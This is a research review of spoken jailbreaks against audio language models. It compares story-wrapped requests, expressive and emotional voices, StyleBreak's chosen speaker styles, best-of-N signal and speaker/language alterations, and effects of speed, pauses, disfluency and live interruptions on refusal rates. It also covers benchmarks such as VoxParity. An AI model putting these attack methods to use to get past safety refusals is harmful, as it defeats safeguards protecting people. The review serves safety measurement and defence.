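Feng and colleagues released their recordings, and Cheng and colleagues released recordings and code. Yu and colleagues used public collections of requests and published their instructions to the synthesiser and the judge, but don't mention releasing the audio. Qian and Li withheld both data and code because of the risk of misuse. Their concern is reasonable, but withholding them makes the study with by far the largest effect the hardest for others to check.

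Part of the conflict could be settled without Qian and Li's data. Qwen2-Audio is open, and so are the angry and fearful recordings to which it gave harmful answers less than 2% of the time. Anyone could rerun the model on those recordings without the typed instruction. If the rate of harmful answers rose to tens of percent, the instruction would be the main cause of the gap. If it stayed near 2%, the more likely cause would be Qian and Li's recordings or their choice of requests.

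## What persuasive scripts and repeated attempts add

The highest published success rates for spoken attacks come from experiments that combine a persuasive script with many attempts. Yu and colleagues, for example, report in their abstract a 98.26% success rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash on AdvBench, after an automated system had revised each spoken prompt over 30 rounds. In each round, the attack compared several styles of delivery and kept the most successful one. The same procedure with an ordinary synthetic voice reached 89.61%.

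Styled delivery therefore added at most 8.65 points. It may have added less, because choosing the best of several styles in every round gives the attacker extra tries. Yu and colleagues say that they matched the attack budget and the number of rounds, but they do not say how the extra styles counted towards the budget. Across three models and three collections of requests, styling raised the average rate from 82.1% to 89.5%. In one of the nine comparisons, Qwen2.5-Omni on JailbreakBench, the rate fell from 80% to 73%.

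### The same story in different voices

Yu and colleagues separated the effects of script and delivery more cleanly in an experiment without the 30 rounds. They presented an existing text jailbreak, which places the harmful request inside a story, as text, in a neutral synthetic voice, and in five expressive styles. The success rates below are averages over the three collections.

| Model | Text | Neutral voice | Average of the five styles | Best style for each collection |
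|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 42.5% | 48.1% | 55.1% | 59.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.1% | 87.3% | 87.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 89.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% | 80.3% |

The script has a far larger effect than expressive delivery. When a neutral voice read the JailbreakBench requests without a script, GPT-4o complied with 1.0% and Gemini with 4.3%. Adding the story raised these rates to 47.3% and 88.0% with the same neutral voice. Expressive delivery raised GPT-4o's rate further, to 60.1% on average, and lowered Gemini's slightly, to 86.1%.

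The GPT-4o figures fit the model in which influences add to a total. Adding about 0.5 to the total raises the rate from 47.3% to 60.1%. The same addition would raise a 1.0% rate to 1.7%, close to the 1.6% that Yu and colleagues measured for an urgent voice without a script. With so few successes, though, the match may be luck. Gemini doesn't follow this pattern, because its rate rose slightly with an urgent voice and no script but fell slightly with styled voices and the script.

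The paper's comparison of neutral and styled voices exaggerates the gain. It labels the styled voice as authoritative, but the figures match the best of the five styles for each model. With the authoritative voice's actual results, the gain for GPT-4o on AdvBench falls from about 9 points to 5 or 6. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the paper gives two different rates for the neutral voice on AdvBench, 80.3% and 56.2%. The authoritative voice added 23 points if the lower rate is right, but made almost no difference if the higher one is. The 80.3% may be a copying mistake, because it is also the average of that model's best styles.

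Another reason to discount the Qwen2.5-Omni result is that only 13.1% of the failed spoken attacks on this model ended in refusals. In the rest, the model stopped early, repeated itself or did both. A styled voice could therefore have raised the success rate by helping the model finish its answer, without changing how often it refused.

Yu and colleagues also repeated the test with a different synthesiser on 50 requests. The authoritative voice worked on five more requests than the plain one with GPT-4o, and on one more with Gemini. The authoritative voice also did better than the plain one in the main experiment, but these samples are too small to estimate the size of the effect.

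### Changing the words and the speaker together

*StyleBreak* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined changes to wording and voice in a single attack. A language model rewrote each request in emotional language, and a synthesiser read it in a voice with a chosen emotion, age and gender. A small neural network, trained on 200 AdvBench requests, learned which of the 70 combinations to try for a given request. The researchers then tested the attack on 50 other AdvBench requests, with three attempts at each.

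The study also added the parts of the attack one at a time, which gives some idea of what each contributed. The rates are averages over Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, MERaLiON and Ultravox.

| Attack | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Original words, plain voice | 4.5% |
| Emotional wording, plain voice | 12.1% |
| Emotional wording, styles of voice chosen at random | 19.2% |
| Emotional wording, styles chosen by the network | 26.9% |

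Each addition contributed between 7 and 8 points on average. Only the second, random voice styles, isolates the effect of the voice, and it changes emotion, age and gender together. It also gives the attacker more variety, because three random styles produce three different speakers. The gain from the last addition can't be divided between voice and words, because the emotion the network chooses determines both. The gains also varied widely between models. Random voice styles added 14.6 points for MERaLiON and 9.4 for Ultravox, but only 1.9 for Qwen2-Audio and 2.6 for Qwen2.5-Omni.

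The network's learned choices did better than random ones on all four models, with the same number of attempts and on new requests. This is a problem for the strict version of the variation explanation, under which it hardly matters which change an attacker makes. However, the network may have learned which emotional wording works and nothing useful about voices.

In separate tests, Li and colleagues kept the original words and changed one feature of the voice at a time. Emotional voices raised the success rate by 9.1 points on average. The rate was 13.3 points higher with elderly voices than with children's voices, and 8.3 points higher with men's voices than with women's. These results suggest that delivery has a larger effect than most of the tests of tone alone found.

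But Ultravox was the most sensitive model. Attacks on it succeeded 4.6 to 6.8 times as often with emotional voices as they had originally. This is hard to reconcile with Billa's finding that Ultravox behaves almost like a cascade. One possible explanation is that the synthesiser, which imitated short clips of real speakers, pronounced words less clearly in some voices than in others. Another is that the classifier counted answers containing little harm as successful attacks. Li and colleagues observed that, under the full attack, Ultravox tended to agree to help without providing explicitly harmful content.

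The choice of measure also affects the results for the other models. The full attack averages 26.9% by the classifier the researchers used for success rates, but 16.6% by their count of policy violations. Both measures give 4.5% for a plain voice with the original words, so the attack's gain is about half as large when only policy violations count.

Li and colleagues also tried the styles learned on Qwen2-Audio against GPT-4o. The styles raised the success rates of four existing attacks by 2.1 to 9.5 percentage points.

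### Thousands of attempts

Hughes and colleagues discovered the best-of-N attack in 2024 while looking for weaknesses in audio models, and later extended it to text and images. For the audio test, people recorded 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, and a program made up to 7,200 randomly altered versions of each. At least one version succeeded for 59% of the requests with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% with Gemini 1.5 Flash, 71% with the realtime version of GPT-4o and 87% with DiVA, an open model. The team switched off Gemini's optional safety filter and counted an answer as a success even if it gave only part of the harmful information.

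These models are now old, so the rates say little about current products. The way success grew with the number of attempts is of more lasting interest. Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate after $N$ attempts, written as a fraction, roughly followed a power law:

$$-\log(\text{success rate}) = aN^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. Suppose, for illustration, that $b$ is 0.3. Because $10^{0.3}$ is about 2, ten times as many attempts halve the logarithm, which means taking the square root of the success rate. A rate of 15% after 100 attempts becomes 39% after 1,000 and 62% after 10,000.

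The success rate would grow much faster if all requests were equally difficult. A rate of 15% after 100 independent attempts would then rise to 80% after 1,000 and nearly 100% after 10,000. Growth is slower because requests differ in difficulty. Hughes and colleagues found that the number of attempts needed was spread fairly evenly over orders of magnitude. An attacker who makes more attempts therefore keeps succeeding on new requests, but each tenfold increase in attempts eventually adds fewer of them.

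The pattern is regular enough that Hughes and colleagues could use the first 1,000 attempts to predict the audio success rates after 7,200, with an average error of 2.5 percentage points. They suggest that the attack may eventually succeed on any request, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this with far more attempts.

Repetition explains only part of the result. With 500 attempts each, altered recordings succeeded against GPT-4o about three times as often as repeats of the unaltered recording, and nearly five times as often against Gemini 1.5 Pro.

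A persuasive script can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attack needs. Adding a spoken introduction, refined by automated search, before every request raised the success rate after 6,000 attempts from 59% to 87% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 70% to 94% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. With the introduction, attacks matched the original success rates after only 31 attempts on Pro and 24 on Flash, roughly 200 times fewer than without it.

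### One attempt and many measure different things

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say that comparing a single-attempt rate with a best-of-N rate is like judging a medical treatment by comparing two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in another. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the two rates measure different things.

Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their text-based attack succeeded against Llama 2 on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for a rival method. But their method could use any of 392 responses to each request, while the rival had only one. Over 392 independent tries, an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

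Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether repeating a request, without any attack, is enough to get a harmful response. They gave Llama 2's 7B chat model 160 plain requests, 50 times each, with its answers set to be highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, which also allowed about 50 tries, reported 88% for the most successful one on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is only approximate. Many of the 160 requests were fairly innocent, including one for tips on using adult dating apps, which makes both rates look worse than they should.

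The extra randomness had a large effect on the best-of-N rate even where the single-attempt rate did not change. In a related experiment with Llama 2, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% on all but the most random settings, while the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries kept rising. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost none, and a small chance is enough when an attacker has 49 tries.

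Judging errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, and its errors are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one of 20 safe answers to the same request will be counted as a success. Hughes and colleagues guarded against this by checking every flagged answer by hand, which few teams do.

### Ten models on the same requests

Feng and colleagues published the best side-by-side comparison in May 2026 with their survey of audio jailbreaks. They tested ten open models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and used the same judge throughout. The plain and scripted recordings got one attempt each, while two best-of-N attacks got 20. One of these attacks altered the signal, such as by changing the pitch or adding noise, and the other changed the speaker and the language.

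| Model | Plain request | Story, one attempt | Signal changes, 20 attempts | Speaker and language changes, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22% | 5% | 62% | 55% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1% | 12% | 3% | 32% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 0% | 37% | 3% | 44% |
| MiDashengLM | 13% | 52% | 37% | 60% |
| MOSS-Audio 4B | 1% | 9% | 6% | 12% |
| MOSS-Audio 8B | 7% | 35% | 34% | 59% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 2% | 20% | 13% | 53% |
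| Qwen3-Omni | 0% | 45% | 1% | 24% |
| Voxtral Mini | 6% | 75% | 24% | 53% |
| Voxtral Small | 19% | 86% | 40% | 66% |
| Average | 7.1% | 37.6% | 22.3% | 45.8% |

Two other kinds of script succeeded less often than the story. Reading a conventional text jailbreak aloud worked 17.6% of the time, and surrounding the request with harmless tasks worked 16.5% of the time.

The unusual voices had 20 attempts and the story had one, so the 45.8% doesn't show that an unusual voice is more dangerous than a story. It doesn't even show that the average unusual voice is more dangerous than a plain one. If each of 20 recordings had the plain voice's 7.1% success rate and succeeded independently of the others, at least one would succeed on 77% of requests. Measuring the effect of a single changed voice would require the success rate per recording, which the comparison doesn't report.

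It does show that the changes themselves matter. The models always chose the most likely next token, so 20 copies of the plain recording would have produced nearly the same answer each time, and the rate would have stayed close to 7.1%. Random variation in the models' answers therefore can't explain the rise to 22.3% or 45.8%. Errors by the judge may have contributed to the rise, although it agreed well with human raters on a sample of responses.

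Feng and colleagues also took more care than most to keep the speech intelligible. They transcribed their recordings with Whisper and regenerated any with too many errors. In a preliminary check of signal changes, the word error rate averaged 1.9%. Garbled words are therefore a less likely explanation for their results than for Roh and colleagues' results with reverberated speech.

The speaker-and-language attack drew on ten languages, three accent strengths, seven emotions or speaking styles, three age groups, two genders and three speaking rates, for 3,780 combinations. About 86% of the recordings were in a language other than English, and a translation service had translated the words for those, so an attack could succeed because of the translation, the voice or both.

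The differences between models give a hint about which matters more. For Qwen3-Omni, DeSTA2.5-Audio and Fun-Audio-Chat, 20 attempts with signal changes succeeded on no more than 3% of the requests, while the speaker-and-language attack succeeded on 24% to 44%. Evidently not every unfamiliar sound gets past these models' safeguards, at least within 20 attempts. Translation is an obvious possible explanation for the difference, and running the same attack in English only would test this. On Audio Flamingo 3, however, signal changes worked better than changes of speaker and language, which is consistent with the variation explanation, and the story lowered the success rate from 22% to 5%.

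Feng and colleagues broke down the successful recordings by language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speaking rate, and found successes spread across all of them. They warn that this breakdown doesn't show the effect of each factor. The first of the 20 recordings was always the plain English one, for example, so plain English features appear often among the successes whether or not they help. A factor's share of the successes also depends on how often the attack tried it.

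The story took much less time than the best-of-N attacks. Each request took 11.9 seconds on the researchers' hardware, including the time to write the script, make the recording, get the answer and judge it. The best-of-N attacks took 58.5 seconds per request with signal changes and 74.8 with changes of speaker and language, while a plain request took 3.3. Dividing these times by the success rates gives about 32 seconds per successful request for the story, 47 for plain requests, 163 for changes of speaker and language, and 262 for signal changes. Asking plainly therefore takes less time per success than either best-of-N attack, but it works on far fewer requests.

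## Fast, slow and halting speech

Irregular speech can cause different problems for a speech model. A uniform change of speed squeezes or stretches the whole recording, while a long pause only adds silence between words. Disfluency includes repeated words or sounds, fillers such as "um", and blocks, in which a person who stutters can't get a sound out. In live conversation, timing also helps the system decide when to reply, so a pause can make the model answer before it has received the whole request.

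The main experiments have tested how speed affects refusals, but they have studied pauses and disfluency mostly as problems of recognition.

| What is irregular | Evidence about refusals | Evidence about recognition or understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the whole recording | Tests of speed alone and of speed mixed with other changes | Word error rates for mixed changes |
| Long pauses | Silence before or after a request, only in mixtures | Transcripts of speakers with aphasia, and questions with added silences |
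| Disfluency | Invented words, which are a rough substitute | Questions with synthetic repetitions, fillers and corrections |
| Timing in live conversation | Anecdotes | Benchmarks of turn-taking |

### What the model loses when speech is faster

Suppose someone speaks a twelve-word request at 150 words a minute. It lasts 4.8 seconds, and because each of Qwen2-Audio's audio tokens covers 40 milliseconds, the language model receives

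$$\frac{4.8}{0.04} = 120 \text{ tokens}.$$

At 235 words a minute, the same request lasts about 3.1 seconds and produces about 77 tokens.

At the faster speed, the model has 6.4 tokens for each word instead of 10. A short word such as "not" that takes 100 milliseconds at the slower speed spans two and a half tokens, but only about one and a half at the faster speed. The model therefore has less detail about the brief sounds that distinguish one word from another. It usually still has enough to recognise the words, since typed English needs only one or two tokens per word. Whisper also made few errors on the recordings that Feng and colleagues checked, whose alterations could include a change of speed.

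People who speak quickly also run words together and shorten some sounds more than others, whereas software that speeds up a recording shortens everything by the same proportion. Such software lets researchers test speed alone, but the results may not apply to natural fast speech.

### Speed, emphasis and intonation in nine models

In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng and colleagues tested speed by slowing down or speeding up each recording without changing its pitch. They also tested "emphasis", which made the opening of the recording louder, and "intonation", which raised the pitch in steps as the sentence went on. The table gives the success rate for the 2,497 more explicit requests (262 for GPT-4o) and the change in percentage points. The last two columns give the range over three strengths of the effect.

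| Model | Unaltered | Slower | Faster | Emphasis | Intonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 47.5% | +2.8 | −2.6 | +0.5 to +1.5 | −13.6 to −4.3 |
| SpeechGPT | 14.1% | −0.8 | +0.2 | −5.0 to −0.3 | −11.8 to −8.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8% | −4.4 | +1.1 | −4.3 to −1.6 | −5.1 to −3.3 |
| SALMONN 7B | 31.4% | +13.3 | +14.3 | +14.4 to +21.4 | −27.6 to −25.0 |
| SALMONN 13B | 31.3% | +16.8 | −22.9 | +16.1 to +20.5 | −1.0 to +11.7 |
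| VITA-1.5 | 3.7% | +2.2 | −0.5 | 0 to +0.4 | +3.7 to +5.6 |
| R1-AQA | 12.6% | +1.0 | +2.0 | +0.6 to +2.0 | +1.6 to +4.7 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18.2% | +1.6 | −2.2 | −1.1 to +1.0 | +0.3 to +3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | +0.4 | +1.5 | +0.4 | +0.4 to +1.5 |

Outside the SALMONN family, speed made little difference. The largest increase was 2.8 points, and GPT-4o's 1.5-point rise with fast speech is four more requests out of 262. If a shortage of audio tokens weakened refusals, fast speech should be riskier than slow speech in most models, but it was riskier in five of the nine and safer in four.

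Qwen2-Audio fits the token explanation a little better, since fast speech was the only one of the 20 alterations that raised its success rate. But the rise was about 27 requests in 2,497, which could be chance, and it is far smaller than the effect Qian and Li found with a fast synthetic voice.

SALMONN 7B's 14.3-point rise with fast speech may be a misprint. Fast speech lowered its rate by 4.2 points on the 2,203 less explicit requests, and lowered SALMONN 13B's rate on both sets. For every other change of ten points or more in the table, the rate moved in the same direction on both sets. If the plus sign should be a minus, fast speech made both SALMONN models much safer, perhaps because they could no longer recognize the words.

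The emphasis results also apply less to human speech than the name suggests. People stress words that matter, whereas this effect made whatever came first louder. It raised both SALMONN models' rates by about as much as background noise did, which again suggests that the models were reacting to unfamiliar sound.

Intonation had larger effects outside the SALMONN family, lowering the rates of BLSP, SpeechGPT and Qwen2-Audio but raising VITA-1.5's from 3.7% to as much as 9.3%. SALMONN 7B almost stopped producing harmful answers, while the larger SALMONN model produced more of them at the strongest setting. A fall like SALMONN 7B's could mean that the model became better at refusing or that it failed to understand the requests, and there were no harmless requests for comparison to show which.

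Varying the speed, emphasis or intonation of the less explicit requests never changed the results of any model outside the SALMONN family by more than 3.4 points.

Other tests change speed only in combination with other features. Cheng and colleagues also varied loudness, background noise, accent and emotion, and tried 32 versions of each of 262 requests. With Qwen2-Audio, at least one version succeeded for 48.8% of requests, compared with 13.3% for the unaltered recordings. With GPT-4o, the figures were 8.4% and 0.7%. GPT-4o's 8.4% is about 22 requests, and if only one version of each worked, as few as 0.3% of all tries succeeded. Neither these results nor those from Feng and colleagues' best-of-20 attacks isolate the effect of speed.

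### How a pause can change the words

A pause can change the transcript of a spoken request, even though it adds no words and should not change the meaning. Whisper, a speech recognition model, writes text one piece at a time and predicts each piece partly from what it has already written. When a stretch of sound contains no speech, the audio does little to constrain these predictions, so Whisper can continue with a plausible sentence that nobody said.

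In the 2024 study *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues looked for such inventions in recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), they ran more than 13,000 clips through Whisper, and about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence, made up associations between people and things, or claimed a false authority.

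The inventions were more common for speakers with longer silences. *Calm-Whisper* (2025), which also describes the study, says that they disproportionately affected people with speech impairments. At a 1% rate, someone who uses a voice assistant twenty times a day would get an invented sentence about every five days.

Whisper invents text much more often when a recording contains no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports an earlier test in which a recent version of Whisper wrote something for 40.3% of recordings without speech, often a stock phrase from subtitles or a repeated acknowledgement. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) added silence or other sounds to speech and found that their length and position affected how often Whisper invented text. Whisper also invented text noticeably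 more often in files longer than 30 seconds, the length of its window. A person speaking at 150 words a minute fits 75 words into that window, but someone speaking at 60 fits only 30, so halting speakers reach the limit with much shorter requests.

In a cascade, the language model cannot tell an invented sentence from a spoken one. If the invented sentence is violent, the model or a moderation filter that reads the transcript might refuse a harmless request. An invented sentence could also make a harmful request look more innocent. These are inferences from how the systems work, since the studies of Whisper measured transcripts, not refusals.

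The risk may differ in end-to-end models such as Qwen2-Audio, which use Whisper's encoder but not its decoder, the part that writes text. But their own language models also generate text piece by piece, so they could invent words in a similar way.

Better recognisers can avoid much of this. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) presents a version of Whisper trained to transcribe speech word for word, with accurate timings. On the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues analysed, the model produced no harmful invented text. It got stuck repeating itself on ten of them, and its developers removed the repetitions by deleting any word lasting less than 50 milliseconds.

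### Stuttered, hesitant and slurred speech

*VocalBench-DF* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 22 speech models answer questions when the speaker hesitates. A speech synthesiser read 2,300 factual questions both fluently and with repetitions, fillers, pauses or changes of mind. A model's score is its accuracy on the disfluent versions divided by its accuracy on the fluent ones, so a score of 1 means the disfluency did not lower accuracy.

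Pauses and fillers reduced accuracy modestly, with average scores of around 0.90. Repeated sounds and words reduced it more. Qwen2-Audio scored 0.81 with pauses but only 0.53 with repetitions. Since it answered 31% of the fluent questions correctly, a score of 0.53 means it answered about 16% correctly when they contained repetitions. Newer models did better. The larger version of Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.95 with pauses and 0.85 with repetitions.

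A cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o averaged 0.95 across all conditions, which also included background noise, while the speech models averaged 0.82. GPT-4o is a much stronger language model than those inside most of the speech models, so the gap doesn't prove that cascades handle disfluency better. Human listeners, who only had to judge whether the meaning was clear, gave the recordings an average of 0.97.

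Some of the worst scores came when a speaker talked about something irrelevant, said "let's start over" and then asked the question. One version of Qwen3-Omni scored 0.29 on these recordings, but 0.99 when the irrelevant talk came after the question. It also scored 0.98 when the speaker asked one question and quickly corrected it to another, so it could follow a question that came last. Liu and colleagues attribute such failures to weakness with long inputs, but the model, or the software that ran it, may instead have cut off the end of the recording. A system that misses the end of a rambling request can miss words that make it harmful or show that it is harmless.

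Synthetic disfluency is simpler than real disfluency. Liu and colleagues inserted repetitions and silences at random, whereas people who stutter tend to get stuck on particular sounds. Their test also has no category for blocks or stretched sounds. *Reasoning Beyond Transcription* (2026) uses recordings of children who stutter, a harder and more realistic test for audio language models.

Dysarthria, in which damage to the nerves or brain affects the muscles used for speech, changes rhythm and speed and slurs individual sounds. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested four conventional recognisers and four multimodal models from OpenAI and Google on 732 recordings from eight people with dysarthria. The best systems had word error rates of 1 to 2% for mild dysarthria, but every system exceeded 51%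 for severe dysarthria. The multimodal models could in principle use context to guess unclear words, but they did no better than the conventional recognisers on the severe cases.

GPT-4o sometimes transcribed severely dysarthric English in the wrong language. Telling it to transcribe word for word cut its error rate from 60.1% to 52.9%, mainly by preventing this mistake. Models often refuse harmful requests less reliably in other languages, so a model that mistakes slurred English for another language might also apply weaker safeguards. This is a guess, since Alsayegh and Masood measured only transcription. Their study also included only four speakers with severe dysarthria, too few to show how common the mistake is.

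Researchers have also tried using a language model to correct a speech recogniser's output. *Bridging ASR and LLMs for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) found that this greatly reduced errors, but error rates rose sharply on recordings from a different collection.

### Can disfluency get a request past a refusal?

None of the jailbreak experiments described so far answers this. *SpeechJBB* leaves disfluencies and spontaneous speech for later work. Feng and colleagues added silence in one of their best-of-20 attacks, but only before or after the request, so they didn't test pauses in the middle of a sentence. They also acknowledge that synthetic speech may not represent spontaneous speakers.

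The closest evidence on stuttering is that success rates rose when *SpeechJBB* added invented words to spoken requests. A stutterer's half-finished words also put meaningless syllables between meaningful words, so they might have a similar effect. But a synthesiser read the invented words fluently, without the pauses or tension of a stutter. A model that has learned to ignore "um" might also still be affected by unfamiliar words.

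Repetitions could also make models safer by accident, because a model may misunderstand harmful requests as well as ordinary questions. A test would therefore need to include harmless requests with the same disfluencies. Ideally, people who stutter would each record both kinds of request.

For those speakers, wrongly refused harmless requests are probably a bigger concern than jailbreaks. An experiment that counted only attack successes would miss them.

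### Pauses and interruptions in live conversation

A recording is already complete when the model receives it, but in a live conversation the system must detect when the speaker has finished. A simple method is to send the model everything said so far once a silence exceeds a set limit. If the limit is short, the system interrupts people who pause to think, but a longer limit delays every reply.

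Suppose a request contains five pauses and each has a 10% chance of exceeding the limit. The chance that the whole request gets through in one piece is

$$(1 - 0.1)^5 \approx 59\%.$$

If each of a speaker's pauses has a 30% chance of exceeding the limit, the chance of finishing the sentence without exceeding it is only 17%. The same setting can therefore work tolerably for one person and fail most of the time for another. These figures are invented and treat pauses as independent, which real pauses are not, but they show how quickly small risks add up over a sentence.

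Splitting a request at a pause can change how dangerous it appears. The locked-out woman might ask how to open a front door without the key, stop for breath, and then say that it is her own door. If the system treats the pause as the end of her turn, the model has to respond before she explains. In other cases, the first part is harmless and the second changes the purpose of the request. The model then has to combine a short fragment with a question it has already begun to answer.

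When a user talks over a refusal, the system can keep either the part the user heard or the full text in the conversation record. If it keeps only the part the user heard, the model may continue from half a sentence that gives no reason for the refusal. If it keeps the full text, the model may respond as if the user had heard an explanation that never played.

Pauses could cut short the long spoken jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues used, making them fail. OpenAI's anecdotal reports suggest that interruptions, by contrast, weakened GPT-4o's safeguards. Neither Shen and colleagues nor OpenAI measured how often a pause or an interruption changed whether a model refused.

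Hughes and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both tested the realtime version of GPT-4o, but they used prepared recordings and did not vary when the speaker paused or interrupted, so they did not test the effects of live timing. Feng and colleagues did not test deployed voice assistants or full-duplex systems, which listen and speak at the same time, and they warn that streaming may make these systems behave differently. They cite Full-Duplex-Bench, which measures how well full-duplex systems take turns. To test how turn-taking affects safety, an experimenter could play the same request with a short pause and with one long enough to trigger a reply, and log what the model had received each time it answered.

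## When a model misreads the speaker or drifts from its instructions

Most people who talk to a voice assistant aren't trying to get past its safeguards, but the model can still fail them without refusing a request. It may ignore part of what the user or developer told it to do, such as a limit on answer length, which is called instruction drift. It may also recognize every word correctly but miss what the voice conveys, such as the locked-out woman's panic.

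### The same instruction, spoken and typed

Early tests of voice assistants mostly measured speech recognition, or general knowledge with clean recordings. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) added variation in the speaker, the surroundings and the content of the request. It grades the text of a model's replies to spoken requests on knowledge, instruction following and safety, according to *VoiceAssistant-Eval* (2025), one of several successors. Another, *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), has more than 6,000 synthetic spoken requests, some in six Indian languages. It tests whether a model calls the right software tool with the right details and refuses unsafe requests.

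When a model fails to follow a spoken instruction, it may have misheard the instruction. *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* (2026) explains that Speech-IFEval, a 2025 benchmark, avoids this problem by giving the instruction as text and making it independent of the recording's content. A model that transcribes the recording perfectly can still fail by ignoring the typed instruction.

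A model can also learn to refuse spoken requests without learning to follow spoken instructions equally well. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, at several points as it learned to take speech as input. The table compares its scores for spoken and typed requests. AdvBench tests refusals, and IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Higher scores are better on both.

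| Training | AdvBench, spoken | AdvBench, typed | IFEval, spoken | IFEval, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, 2,000 steps | 77.5% | 96.7% | 15.6% | 20.2% |
| Whole model, 10,000 steps | 98.5% | 99.0% | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Small adapter, 2,000 steps | 32.2% | 88.1% | 11.4% | 32.2% |
| Small adapter, 8,000 steps | 83.1% | 88.5% | 13.8% | 21.8% |

When the researchers trained the whole model, the gap between spoken and typed refusals almost disappeared, but the gap in instruction following stayed at about five points. With the adapter, a small set of added parameters, the instruction gap shrank from 21 points to 8, mostly because the model got worse at following typed instructions. A smaller gap therefore isn't always an improvement. This model was poor at following both spoken and typed instructions, and a larger one might behave differently.

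How much accuracy models lose on spoken input also depends on the task. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026), four models answered spoken questions less accurately than typed ones. On a set of reasoning problems, Qwen2.5-Omni lost 12.8 points, and transcribing the speech first recovered 7.5 of them. On a set of knowledge questions, transcribing first made the results worse.

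There is less direct evidence on how accent, emotion and language affect instruction following, and much of it comes from safety tests. In *SpeechJBB*, models carried out fewer harmless requests when the requests mixed two languages other than English. In Savoldi and colleagues' tests, GPT-realtime-2 gave more irrelevant answers to non-native speakers of English. Both results may be due to misheard words rather than ignored instructions. Emotion raises a different problem because developers sometimes want a speaker's emotion to change what the model does.

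### Decisions that should depend on the voice

Suppose a utility customer agrees to have the supply disconnected on Friday while a medical monitor beeps in the background. Going by the transcript alone, the system should book the disconnection, but the beeping means it should place a hold, because someone in the home may depend on electrical equipment. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, built a benchmark called VoxParity from 183 such scenarios in 14 sectors. Nearly all of them have one fixed transcript and at least two recordings that require different actions. The system chooses a command from a menu and a program checks the choice, so the scores don't depend on a judge model. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) also keeps the words fixed while the right response changes, but it doesn't check executed commands.

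A system might act differently on two recordings only because noise hid a word. To rule this out, Mangla compared each system with a cascade of Whisper and a text model. Let $A$ be a system's score with the audio and $T$ its score with the exact transcript. A system passes if

$$(A_{\text{system}} - T_{\text{system}}) - (A_{\text{cascade}} - T_{\text{cascade}}) > 0$$

by more than chance would explain. The second bracket removes whatever transcription alone changes.

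Mangla tested 28 systems from 11 companies in September 2026. Of the 23 that also accepted text, 11 passed. Only one of the seven live voice agents among them passed, and neither of the two OpenAI systems did. On calls where the sound mattered, the median system scored 0.34 out of 1, the same as the cascade.

The 28 systems carried out the routine request on 41% of calls where the sound indicated that the caller needed protection. They took an unneeded protective step on 12% of ordinary calls. The first figure is higher partly because the words in every call suggested the routine action. Given only the transcript, the 23 systems that could take text carried out the routine request on 54% of calls where the caller needed protection. Giving them the audio lowered that rate by 12 points and didn't make them overreact more often.

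Some of these errors are also instruction drift. In many scenarios, the system's instructions stated the rule that linked the sound to the action. Systems carried out the routine request on 40% of the protective calls with a stated rule and 43% of those without one. The two groups of scenarios differed in other ways, so this comparison may understate how much a rule helps. When Mangla added missing rules for two models, the models chose the correct action 17 percentage points more often.

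The table shows results for the four highest-scoring systems, two of which are Gemini models. Mangla counted a system as having heard the cue if it picked the right description of the sound from a list.

| Request | What the voice or background adds | Heard it | Carried out the routine request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule a disconnection | A medical monitor | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Refill an inhaler | Breathlessness | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
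| Send someone for the bags | A frightened whisper | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Elder-care check-in | Slurred speech | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Take a debt payment | Sobbing | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Open a flood claim | Panic | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Book a doctor's appointment | Gasping | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

These systems usually acted on alarm in the speaker's voice. When they heard panic, gasping, grief or a whisper under threat, they carried out the routine request only 6% of the time, compared with 52% for quieter states such as confusion, resignation or slurred speech. Mangla grouped the emotions this way after seeing the data, so the contrast needs a new test. The calls themselves may also explain part of the difference, since about 20 volunteers who played the same scenarios as a game also followed the words more often for quiet states than for alarm (26% against 7%).

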